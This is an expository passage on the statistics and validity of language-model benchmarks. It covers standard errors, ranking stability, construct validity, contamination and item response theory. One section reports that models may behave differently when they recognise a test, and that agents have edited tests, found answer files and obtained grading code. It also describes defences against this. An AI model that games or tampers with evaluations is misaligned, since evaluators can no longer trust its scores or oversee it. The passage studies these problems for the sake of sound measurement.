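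Suppose model A gets 82% on the same 500 items and model B gets 80%. If we know only the totals, the standard error of the difference is √(1.72² + 1.79²), or about 2.5 points. A's lead is 0.8 standard errors, short of the 1.96 that researchers usually require.

But both models answered the same items, so they share some of the luck. An unusually hard set of items would lower both scores and leave the difference much the same. A paired comparison takes this into account through the correlation *r* between the models' results on each item:

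SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*r* × SE_A × SE_B)

With *r* = 0.7, the standard error falls to 1.4 points. The lead is now 1.5 standard errors, which is still not significant. These counts would produce that correlation:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 382 | 28 |
| A wrong | 18 | 72 |

Models A and B had the same result on 454 of the 500 items, which don't help to decide between them. On the other 46, A won 28 and B won 18, giving A a two-point lead overall. A fair coin tossed 46 times would give a split at least that uneven nearly one time in five. If these proportions stayed the same, the lead would become statistically significant at about 880 items, or at nearly 3,000 if we compared only the models' total scores.

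A correlation of 0.7 is also rather optimistic. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the paired standard error is about as large as the standard error of one model's score. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, which would put A's lead at only 1.1 standard errors.

Asking each question several times and averaging the results often helps more than pairing alone. HumanEval, a programming benchmark, has only 164 items. For models that solve about half of them, Wang puts the smallest significant lead at 11 points when comparing totals, 8 points when pairing single answers, and 2 to 4 points when pairing averaged answers. Averaging removes only the randomness in the answers, so its benefit is limited. In Miller's example with evenly spread difficulties, two answers per item cut the variance by a third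 and four cut it by half, but additional answers can never cut it by more than two thirds in total.

The formula for the standard error also assumes the items are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions about it wrong. Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 points when allowing for the dependence between them. The same adjustment raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM, which has the same 250 maths problems in ten languages.

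The formula leaves out effects of the set-up, such as a prompt wording that lowers every score. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If that held for the example above, the real standard error of an 80% score would be between 3 and 4.5 points.

### One score, two questions

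How large the margin should be also depends on what the score is for. NIST AI 800-3, summarised in NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the particular questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the larger population of questions like them.

A model that always answers the same 50 of 100 questions correctly has a benchmark accuracy of exactly 50%, with no uncertainty, and every rerun will give the same result. As an estimate of generalized accuracy, the same 50% has a standard error of 5 points, because another 100 questions might include more of the kind the model gets wrong. Benchmark accuracy is the right measure when the questions themselves are the goal. Wang's examples are a driving test whose questions are published in advance and a list of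 important open problems. Most benchmark users care about generalized accuracy.

NIST analysed results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual formula gives a valid margin of error for generalized accuracy but too wide a margin for benchmark accuracy. NIST also tried generalized linear mixed models, which estimate an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each question. The mixed models give narrower margins but require more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check.

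Scores on two tests with the same average can also vary for different reasons. The models scored about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which has questions about whether arguments are valid. On the penguin test, the models were more consistent when given the same question again, but their results differed more between questions. Other things equal, rerunning the same questions should therefore change the fallacies score more, and using a new set of questions should change the penguin score more.

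The weak point of generalized accuracy is that it treats benchmark questions as a random sample from an imaginary population of similar questions. People write or select the questions, and another team following the same instructions may end up with harder ones. The standard error doesn't include that risk, which turned out to be large in image recognition.

### Rankings that held while scores fell

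ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, was the main test of image recognition in the 2010s. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) evaluated models on a new test set, built by closely following the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, far more than sampling error could explain, but the models' ranking hardly changed.

The size of the drop depended on which photographs the researchers included. One version of the new test used only photographs whose labels had been accepted by at least 70% of annotators. With five guesses per photograph, the 13 best models lost between 0.5 and 1 point on this version, and none moved more than one place in the ranking.

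Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, tried a much bigger change. They built a dataset the same size as ImageNet but with entirely different classes, selecting web images by their captions, without human annotators. They then trained nine well-known designs, from AlexNet of 2012 to recent ones, from scratch on the new data, each with the same tuning budget. Accuracy ranged from about 40 to 60%, compared with 57 to 85% on ImageNet, but the ranking was identical. The relative gains were also similar, with the best design about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets.

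In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt concludes that the main scientific product of benchmarks is their rankings, because scores don't carry over even between similar datasets. He finds it surprising that the rankings do carry over. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians advise locking a test set away, but machine-learning researchers published theirs and competed on them for years.

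The evidence is strong for models that clearly differ but weaker for close competitors, because the nine designs in *ImageNot* were milestones spread over 28 points of accuracy. Salaudeen and Hardt mention an earlier study by Kornblith and colleagues in which rankings did not fully carry over to some smaller, older datasets, although the correlation with ImageNet was still strong.

### Unequal preparation

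Hardt doesn't think this stability extends to language models as people now test them. One reason is that the designs in *ImageNot* all learned from the same pictures, while each AI company chooses its own training text and often keeps it secret. Some of that text resembles the tests. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". They don't consider it malpractice, unlike contamination, in which the test items themselves get into the training data. But it means a worse model can score higher than a better one because more of its training text resembled the test.

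The proposed remedy is to train every model on a benchmark's practice material before testing it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) did this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. The extra training raised the average τ between benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average agreed on the order of about 76% of model pairs before the training and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and between the two mathematics tests it rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

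Much of the disagreement between language-model benchmarks seems to come from unequal practice. But the largest models in the experiment had 14 billion parameters, and outsiders can't retrain models whose weights are secret, including the strongest ones. The procedure also shows which model is the best starting point for further training, while most people use a model as it comes. Zhang and colleagues accept this and present their method as a complement to ordinary testing.

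The choice of practice material can also change the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, differed by more than 16 points depending on the collection. They propose letting models practise on the test questions themselves, with the correct answer given for only one. The model tries each of the other questions several times and is rewarded for agreeing with its own most common answer. Changing which question came with its answer moved the score by less than a point.

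With this method, the specially trained reasoning models' average lead of 27 points over the model they were built from nearly vanished. One exception, a model trained on the output of the stronger DeepSeek-R1, kept a consistent lead. To check whether practising on the test questions inflated the scores, Wang and Heckel also let models practise on one half of the questions and tested them on the other. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

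### How a weak model can reorder the leaders

Hardt's other reason is that people test language models on many tasks and then combine the results into one ranking. Some leaderboards rank models by win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins across all tasks. In the invented example below, A and B are the leaders, and W is a weaker model added later.

| Tasks | Order before | Order after adding W |
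|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | A, B | A, B, W |
| 4 and 5 | B, A | B, W, A |

Before W is added, A wins three of its five comparisons with B, so A leads by 60% to 40%. A and B are then each compared with W five times. A beats W three times, which brings it to 6 wins out of 10. B beats W all five times, which brings it to 7 out of 10. B now leads, although the results between A and B have not changed and W wins only 20% of its comparisons.

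The order of the leaders depends on which weak model somebody submits. W's results are arguably useful because they show how badly A does on tasks 4 and 5, but if the newcomer had instead lost to both leaders on every task, A would have stayed in front, with 8 wins to B's 7.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, connect this to a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about voting. If we treat tasks as voters and models as candidates, no method that uses only the rankings on each task can meet all of these conditions:

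1. No single task decides the overall ranking.
2. If every task puts one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
3. The order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two.
4. The method works for every possible combination of rankings, with at least three tasks and three models.

Win rates violate the third condition. Deciding each pair by a majority of tasks would satisfy it, and A would stay ahead of B in the example. But majorities can form a cycle, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A, which leaves no ranking.

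Averaging the scores avoids the problem with added models, but makes the result depend on how widely each task spreads the scores. Suppose A gets 90 and 60 on two tasks, and B gets 80 and 68. A leads on average by 75 to 74. If half the answers in the first task's key were replaced with random ones, A would still beat B on that task, but by about 5 points instead of 10, so B would lead overall.

Zhang and Hardt examined 18 benchmark collections and found that the more the tasks disagreed, the more such irrelevant changes could alter the ranking. In HELM, a large collection of tests that uses win rates, adding lower-ranked models reordered the top fifth of the ranking. Zhang and Hardt searched for the most damaging changes, so rankings probably move less in most cases than their results show.

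Arrow's impossibility result also need not apply to real benchmarks, because they don't produce every possible combination of rankings. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) finds a helpful pattern in HELM's results for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, where the rankings are single-peaked. This means the models can be lined up so that, on each task, one model ranks first and the others rank lower the further they are from it on either side. With such rankings and an odd number of tasks, majority voting can't produce a cycle. Giving models equal practice should also help, since rankings are easier to combine when they mostly agree.

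### Shared protocols and shared data

Differences between set-ups are easier to handle when evaluators record what they did. The ten members of NAAIMES (nine countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan, and the European Union) agreed on their first guidance in July 2026. Before that, several national institutes had tested the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, to compare their methods, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *A pilot testing exercise*.

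The guidance recommends keeping full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, along with the model version, the provider, the version of the testing code and all settings. Evaluators should ask each question several times, report a margin of error, and compare early results with published scores to catch a faulty set-up. They should grade all models the same way, but prompts may differ if the aim is to measure each model's best performance. Two teams can therefore both follow the guidance and still get different scores.

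Evaluators who adjust their prompts should do so on separate items. As a rule of thumb, NAAIMES suggests using 70 to 80% of the items for adjustments and keeping the rest for the final result. This prevents a team from fitting its prompts to the test, but it makes the result less precise. With 500 items, only 100 to 150 would remain, and the standard error of an 80% score would rise from 1.8 points to between 3.3 and 4.

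The guidance covers automatically graded tests and leaves out most problems specific to agents. UK AISI, a member of the network, says in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that agents will get particular attention next.

Another approach is to have one organisation run the tests. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST announced such a programme in July 2026. Developers submit models, and NIST scores them with the same measures on data that developers can't see. Central testing removes many differences between set-ups, and hiding the data makes it harder to train for the test, but outsiders can't check the hidden questions for mistakes.

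*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish every item, answer and score by default, where law and ethics allow. It also introduces OpenEval, a public archive with more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models. Such data would let anyone make the paired comparison described above. Readers who see only the totals of 410 and 400 right answers can't tell whether A won the disputed items by 28 to 18, which is not significant, or by 12 to 2, which would be. The drawback is that published items can end up in the training data of later models.

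Shared data lets others check a calculation, but it can't replace running the evaluation again. In Costa's audit of the evidence behind forecasts of AI progress, 52 of the 71 quantitative results came from METR's time-horizon programme. The audit covers a selected sample, and Costa credits METR with documenting its limitations well. But results that share tasks and methods can share errors, and another team would have to measure the same models over the same period to find them.

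## Validity: whether a score measures what it is said to measure

Rerunning a test can't show what it measures. BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, has a question that states only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right choice is "not answerable", and a program marks the answers. Suppose a model gives identical answers every time, so every laboratory gets the same score. If the model picks John, it may have applied a stereotype about men, or it may have reasoned badly and missed that the text gives no answer, but the score is the same in both cases.

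Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see which benchmarks rank models alike. Accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Companies often publish no other bias result with a new commercial model. Readers take a higher score to mean that the new model is less prejudiced, but it may mean that the model reasons better.

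### Three theories of validity

One way to check a test is to compare its scores with a criterion, which is psychologists' term for something already known to be right. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, pointed out that many qualities have no criterion. For example, a psychologist might check a test of compulsive rigidity against a psychiatrist's ratings. But the psychiatrist may have rated a patient as rigid because he straightened a blotter on the desk, and a rating made on that basis is no better founded than the test.

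They proposed instead to define a construct by the laws that connect it to other things, and called this system of laws a nomological network. In their invented example, scores on a supposed anxiety test correlate 0.45 with how tense a student's fraternity brothers think he is, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. The scores hardly correlate with social class or career aims, which counts against the rival theory that the test measures academic ambition. Psychologists now call these two kinds of evidence convergent validity (the test agrees with other measures of the same quality) and discriminant validity (it agrees less with measures of different qualities).

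Such correlations can put limits on how much of a score reflects the construct. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose we define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16% of the consistent variation in its scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with performance on laboratory puzzles that require creativity, perhaps 36% is relevant. The true share seems to lie between 36% and 84%. Further studies could narrow this range.

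When an expected correlation does not appear, however, the fault could lie in either test or in the idea of the construct. The approach also takes a lot of work. Schimmack finds in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have followed the 1955 advice to quantify validity in this way, so the validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown.

*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposed a simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. This is close to the realist account of measurement, and it excludes some tests that would count as valid if correlation were enough. Among schoolchildren, for example, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age, but it isn't a valid measure of vocabulary because vocabulary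 doesn't affect it. Under this definition, a test's validity depends on facts about causes that nobody may be able to establish.

*Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) treats validity as a property of what people conclude from scores and do with them, not of the test itself. The same arithmetic test might justify placing a pupil in a remedial class but not hiring an accountant. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies this approach to machine learning. The measurements alone don't imply the conclusion, so the evaluator has to list the extra assumptions needed to reach it and look for evidence on each.

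Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that this uses one word for two incompatible questions: whether a score means what people say it means, and whether it is right to use the score for a particular purpose. A perfectly accurate intelligence test could still be a bad way to decide who may vote.

### A mathematics benchmark read as a measure of reasoning

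The interpretation of a score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, depends on the choice of theory. "Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems", which introduced the set, called it useful for probing "informal reasoning ability", and many people read scores on mathematics benchmarks as evidence of reasoning in general.

On Cronbach and Meehl's view, a reasoning benchmark should rank models much as other reasoning benchmarks do, and less like benchmarks of factual knowledge. Desai and colleagues tested this with individual answers. They took two benchmarks at a time, hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them in two ways, giving each model either a single ability for both benchmarks or a separate ability for each. If the benchmarks measure different things, separate abilities should predict better. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, separate abilities improved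 the prediction by an average of 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks, but by only 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark. The reasoning benchmarks therefore had no more in common with each other than with tests of knowledge. The method can detect a difference where one exists, since the improvement was 0.062 when a benchmark that tests whether models refuse dangerous requests was paired with one that tests whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones.

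This weakens the claim that such benchmarks measure reasoning in particular. It doesn't prove that reasoning and knowledge are one ability, because Desai and colleagues did not first remove the general advantage that some models have at most tasks. They also found that, among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a format (multiple choice, exact match or an LLM judge) predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as testing the same concept.

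Under the causal theory, validity can be tested by experiment. If differences in reasoning produce the differences in score, then changing something irrelevant to the reasoning, such as a name in a word problem, should not change the score. Yet *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis by Ryan Kearns made public in February 2026, cites studies in which new names or paraphrases drastically shifted models' scores. In other work, scores on some mathematics benchmarks correlated with how often particular numbers occur in the training data. Something other than reasoning therefore caused part of the variation in scores, at least in the models those studies tested.

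The argument-based approach begins with the conclusion someone wants to draw. Freiesleben and Zezulka set out four steps, which would go roughly like this for GSM8K:

1. State the conclusion: the model can reason its way through unfamiliar problems.
2. List the assumptions it needs: the model has not seen the items, its failures come from reasoning and not from reading or arithmetic, and grade-school problems are a fair sample of problems that need reasoning.
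3. Collect evidence on each assumption. The creators of GSM8K gave their own model a calculator to reduce arithmetic slips, but they also noted that the problems test reading comprehension.
4. Narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of grade-school mathematics, but want more clarity from anyone who uses its scores to make claims about logical reasoning.

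The theories can also disagree about a benchmark whose scores predict performance. Suppose a hospital finds that models with high GSM8K scores make fewer mistakes with drug doses, but only because larger models are better at both. Kane's approach could justify using the scores to choose a model, while Borsboom and his colleagues would deny that the scores measure reasoning about doses. The cause matters to the hospital too, because if a company trains a small model intensively on word problems, its score will rise but its dosing mistakes may not fall, and the hospital could choose the wrong model.

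### Four levels between an idea and a number

Much of the trouble with validity starts before anyone writes a test item. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) distinguish four levels in the measurement process, following a scheme by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. The table applies these levels to GSM8K. The entry for the second level is a reconstruction, because GSM8K's creators never wrote it out in full.

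| Level | What it contains | For GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by the word | Mathematical reasoning, from counting change to proving theorems |
| Systematized concept | An explicit definition that says what to observe | Solving word problems that take several steps of basic arithmetic, as shown by a correct final answer |
| Measurement instruments | The procedures that produce the numbers | The problems, the instructions to the model, the answer key, the exact-match program and the averaging rule |
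| Measurements | The numbers | For example, 80% correct |

Separating the levels helps because errors at different levels need different people to fix them. If the program rejects "1,000" because the answer key has "1000", a programmer can fix the bug. If a model reaches the right answer through two mistakes that cancel out, the program works as intended when it marks the answer correct. Whether the model's work should count as reasoning depends on how reasoning is defined, which a mathematics teacher may be better able to judge than a programmer. Some benchmarks grade the intermediate steps to catch such cases.

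Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often go straight from a broad concept to a test without first defining the concept precisely. People cite the benchmarks MATH and FrontierMath as tests of mathematical reasoning, but MATH starts from "problem-solving abilities" and FrontierMath from AI's potential contributions to mathematical research. Two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, left crowdworkers to decide what counted as a stereotype, including whether a true generalisation about a group could be one.

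With this framework, we can tell whether two people who disagree about a score disagree about the concept or about the software, though it doesn't determine which definition of reasoning is right.

### What 445 benchmark papers reported

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark designers do this work. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of them and 2020 to 2024 for the rest. A keyword search left 2,189 papers. A language model, GPT-4o mini, narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts read those and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The experts answered a fixed list of questions about what each benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its claims.

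Most papers (78.2%) defined the quality they wanted to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The tasks often differed from the intended use, and fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. Of the benchmarks, 12.3% took all their items from easily available data, and another 27.0% took some of them from it. Convenient items can bias a test in ways that are easy to miss. For example, the American mathematics exam AIME forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, and a model's success on them doesn't predict how it will handle more awkward numbers.

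Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. About a third (35.2%) compared it with other benchmarks of similar qualities, and about a third (32.4%) compared it with human performance. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

These figures describe only what researchers wrote down, and a benchmark can be valid even if nobody argued that it was. They also leave out tests that companies publish outside conferences. For the 46 papers that two experts reviewed independently, agreement was moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Differences of a few points between categories therefore mean little, though no plausible error would turn 16% into a majority.

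The review recommends measuring the side skills that a test requires. For instance, if a benchmark requires answers in a strict format, evaluators can test formatting separately and allow retries, so that a missing bracket in a correct answer isn't mistaken for a failure to reason.

### Abilities that depend on size

A different approach is to take many flawed benchmarks and work out statistically which abilities lie behind them. Psychologists do this with factor models. In the usual notation,

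*x* = *Lf* + *e*

where *x* is the list of one model's scores, *f* is a shorter list of hidden abilities, *L* says how much each score depends on each ability, and *e* is error peculiar to each test, such as confusing instructions.

With language models, this method tends to produce one very large ability that affects nearly everything, which Kearns suspected was largely a stand-in for model size. Computer scientists had developed a rival method, observational scaling laws, which compresses benchmark scores into a few numbers and uses those to predict results on new tasks. The rival method includes model size but has no term for error, so quirks of particular tests end up in the estimated abilities.

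Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the two. Size influences the hidden abilities, and the abilities influence the scores, with room for error:

*f* = *w* log *n* + *u*

*x* = *Lf* + *e*

Here *n* is the number of parameters, *w* measures how strongly each ability grows with size, and *u* is the part size doesn't explain. Because scores can't go above 100% or, on average, much below guessing, Kearns first converted them to an unbounded scale. The data were results from 4,395 openly available models on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, which range from logic puzzles to detecting sarcasm.

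An ordinary factor model found one dominant ability that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. In the structured model, the three largest abilities accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The results suggest that converting the scores removed most of the dominant factor, although the thesis credits the structured model. A factor model with converted scores and no information about size gave almost the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%.

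The comparison of model fit was also mixed. AIC and BIC, which weigh fit against complexity, favoured including size, while the measures of absolute fit were slightly better without it.

To compare the structured model with observational scaling laws, Kearns left out one task at a time, estimated the abilities from the other 18, fitted to the lower four-fifths of scores on the missing task, and predicted the top fifth. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for observational scaling laws and 3.56 for size alone. The structured model had the lower error on 12 of 19 tasks, but its advantage over observational scaling laws was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64). About 70% of the difference in the averages came from one task, on sequences of events in time.

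The structured model is promising because its assumptions make sense and it predicted at least as well as its rival, but it doesn't yet provide a validated measure of reasoning. Kearns describes the first ability as the earliest to grow with size, covering simple counting and parsing, the second as covering reasoning steps and sarcasm, and the third as keeping track of many steps. These descriptions came after the analysis, which could group the tasks in any way. All 19 tasks were multiple choice, so the abilities might also partly reflect skill at that format, which Desai and colleagues found to matter.

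### When the answers are in the training data

A model trained on the test items can give the right answers from memory. Such contamination violates the first assumption in the argument about GSM8K. Bean and colleagues note that it is likely even when developers act in good faith, because benchmarks are public and training text comes from all over the internet. They also describe a slower form, in which researchers spend years keeping whichever methods raise the score on one benchmark, so that the methods become fitted to that benchmark even if no model is ever trained on the answers.

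Teachers call this problem coaching, and Cronbach and Meehl report a useful distinction between its effects. If coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their test scores, the test still measures something about their intellect, but if only the scores improve, the test is a poor measure. The equivalent check for a language model is to test it on new questions of the same kind. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which performance dropped significantly on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, and they consider contamination the likely reason.

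A lower score on new test items doesn't prove contamination, because the new items may be harder, as they probably were in the ImageNet replication. Contamination is a better explanation when some models' scores fall much further than those of other models that had the same original score.

Test designers can keep some questions secret or generate new ones with a program. They can also put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in the test files so that developers can find the test and remove it from their training text. This works only if developers search for the string, and it doesn't catch copies of the questions posted elsewhere without it.

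### Systems that recognise a test or tamper with the score

Benchmark questions often look different from ordinary requests. They may be unusually tidy, include instructions about answer format, or describe a suspiciously convenient chance to misbehave. A model that detects these signs may behave differently than it would with a real user, much as Volkswagen's cars ran differently in emissions tests than on the road.

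How much it matters that a model can recognise a test depends on the construct. Knowing that a sum is part of a test doesn't reveal the answer. But a model that recognises a test of whether it refuses dangerous requests can score well without being disposed to refuse them in ordinary use. Personality tests have the same weakness. Cronbach and Meehl mention experiments that compared people's scores when they were told to be truthful with their scores when told to make themselves look good to an employer. A large difference between the two sets of scores limits how well the test can describe typical behaviour.

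An evaluator can run a similar experiment by giving a model the same request twice, once as an obvious test item and once among ordinary work. A difference in behaviour would show that the test score is not a reliable guide to how the model behaves in ordinary work. Finding no difference is less informative, since the model may have detected that both requests were tests.

Agents that can run programs can also change their score without doing the task. They might edit the tests meant to check their software, or find the file with the answers. In 2026, AI agents in real evaluations obtained grading code and changed settings that evaluators had meant to keep out of their reach.

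Interference is the clearest failure on the causal theory, because the score then depends on access to the grading system and hardly at all on the ability being tested. The score can still be repeatable, since an agent that finds the answer file every time will get a perfect score every time. Evaluators can keep the grading on a separate computer and read logs of the agent's actions. They can also include tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, such as writing a program that must pass two contradictory tests, so that any success reveals tampering.

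### Whether reasoning in people and in models is the same construct

Even a benchmark with clean items that no system tampers with faces the objection that "reasoning" is a concept people developed to describe people. A human exam works partly because human minds are regular in certain ways. An examiner can set ten hard questions and leave out the easy ones because someone who passes the hard ones can almost certainly answer the rest. We can't assume the same of a system that learned from a large part of the internet and may fail when a name in the question changes.

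Kearns adds a statistical version of the objection. Factor models assume a sample from a stable population, but it is unclear what that population would be for language models. Companies release the versions that did well in their own tests, each year's models differ greatly from the last, and, unlike people, models have a known size that predicts much of their performance.

Attempts to apply human categories directly to language models have not gone well. Kearns describes a study by Ilić and Gignac, who tried to sort the results of 591 models into abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. They could not get an acceptable fit with these abilities, but they could with one general ability, which accounted for about 66% of the variation, and a second that mixed reading and writing with specialist knowledge. The number of parameters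 explained only 25% of the variation in the general ability, so Kearns goes too far in thinking that it is best explained as a proxy for size. Something else must be involved, perhaps the amount or quality of training.

Wallach and colleagues reply that they want to borrow the social scientists' methods, not their tests. They warn against giving models competency exams designed for humans and interpreting the results as if a human had taken them. Under their approach, an evaluator who uses the word "reasoning" has to say what it would look like in a language model and defend that definition. Kearns goes further and would derive the categories of ability from the models' results, but those categories may not correspond to anything a user would want to know about.

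Cronbach and Meehl's theory offers a third reply. Physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and the temperature of the air in a room, although no instrument can measure both, because the same theory connects the two. By the same reasoning, a construct carries over from people to models to the extent that its laws do. The dispute then becomes a set of questions that experiments can answer, such as whether models that solve hard problems also solve easier versions, or whether their errors increase with the number of steps. If some of these relations hold and others fail, "reasoning" would be a fair description of models for some purposes and misleading for others.

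Many practical claims don't need a human construct such as reasoning. Someone who wants a model to check invoices can test it on a fair sample of invoices without deciding whether the model reasons. People have to answer that question when they want to predict success at tasks nobody has tested, which is the main reason for speaking of abilities.

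## Ability scales built from test answers and task demands

A percentage score depends on how good the model is and how hard the items are. A model can get 90% on one mathematics test and 20% on another without any change in its skill. To predict its result on a third test, we need one number for the model and separate numbers for the items. Evaluators can infer these numbers from the right and wrong answers of many models, or they can first rate the items against written descriptions of their demands and then see how far up the scale a model gets.

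### From a list of answers to an ability

Item response theory (IRT) takes the first route. Its two-parameter version gives the chance that a model answers an item correctly as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is the item's discrimination. Discrimination measures how sharply the item separates models just below its difficulty from models just above it. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering the item correctly. In this invented test, the proof is the hardest item and discriminates best.

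| Item | Difficulty *b* | Discrimination *a* | Chance at ability 0 | Chance at ability 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −1 | 1 | 73% | 88% |
| Word problem | 0 | 1 | 50% | 73% |
| Proof | 1 | 2 | 12% | 50% |

Suppose model A solves the sum and the word problem but not the proof, while model B solves the sum and the proof but not the word problem. The usual estimate of a model's ability is the value of θ that makes its answers most probable. If A's ability were 0, the probability of its three answers would be 0.73 × 0.50 × 0.88 = 0.32, where 0.88 is the chance of failing the proof. The probability is also 0.32 at an ability of 1, and it is highest at an ability of 0.52. For B, the probability is 0.04 at an ability of 0 and 0.12 at an ability of 1, and it is highest at an ability of 1.31. B's estimated ability is therefore much higher than A's, although both models got two items right. Jo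 and Wilson warn that evaluators who don't state which theory of capability they are using can easily misread such differences.

B's lead comes from the proof's discrimination, not its difficulty. If all three items had a discrimination of 1, both models would get an ability of 0.80, because B's failure on an easier item would exactly offset its success on the hard one.

In practice nobody knows the items' values beforehand, so a program estimates them together with the abilities, using a table of every model's result on every item. Items that nearly every model solves get a low difficulty, and items that strong models solve but weak ones fail get a high discrimination. The answers don't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty changes none of the predicted chances, and neither does doubling them all while halving every discrimination. Evaluators must therefore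 choose a zero and a unit, and the result is at best an interval scale.

Multiple-choice tests need a third number per item because even a very weak model gets about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. The three-parameter version starts the curve at that level instead of at zero.

Once the items have values, a few well-chosen items can replace the full set. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applied the method to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, answered by 192 models, and predicted models' results using 1 to 3% of the questions.

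### What equal discrimination adds

If every item has the same discrimination, the formula becomes the Rasch model, after Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. Its main attraction is that an item's difficulty drops out when we compare two models. On the sum, a model with ability 1 has odds of success of 7.4 to 1, and a model with ability 0 has odds of 2.7 to 1, so the first model's odds are 2.7 times as high. On the word problem the odds are 2.7 and 1, which gives the same ratio. On the proof, with its discrimination of 2, the ratio is 7.4, but with a discrimination of 1 it would be 2.7 again. Two models that took different tests can therefore be compared, provided the Rasch model fits and the items already have difficulties on a common scale. (The Bradley-Terry model behind Arena's ratings has the same form, with an opponent's strength in place of an item's difficulty.)

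When items differ in discrimination, even their order of difficulty can depend on the test-taker's ability. The proof is much harder than the word problem at ability 0 but slightly easier at ability 3, where the chance of success is 98% on the proof and 95% on the word problem.

Under the Rasch model, the number of right answers also contains all the information the answers give about a language model's ability. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, another chapter of its textbook, proves a converse: if success depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, and the total score is all we need to estimate ability, then the curve must be the logistic one in Rasch's formula. The chapter concludes that evaluators should check whether the Rasch model fits before they trust an average score. That seems right if the average is supposed to measure an ability, but the check is unnecessary for someone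 who only wants to know how many of these particular tasks a language model can do.

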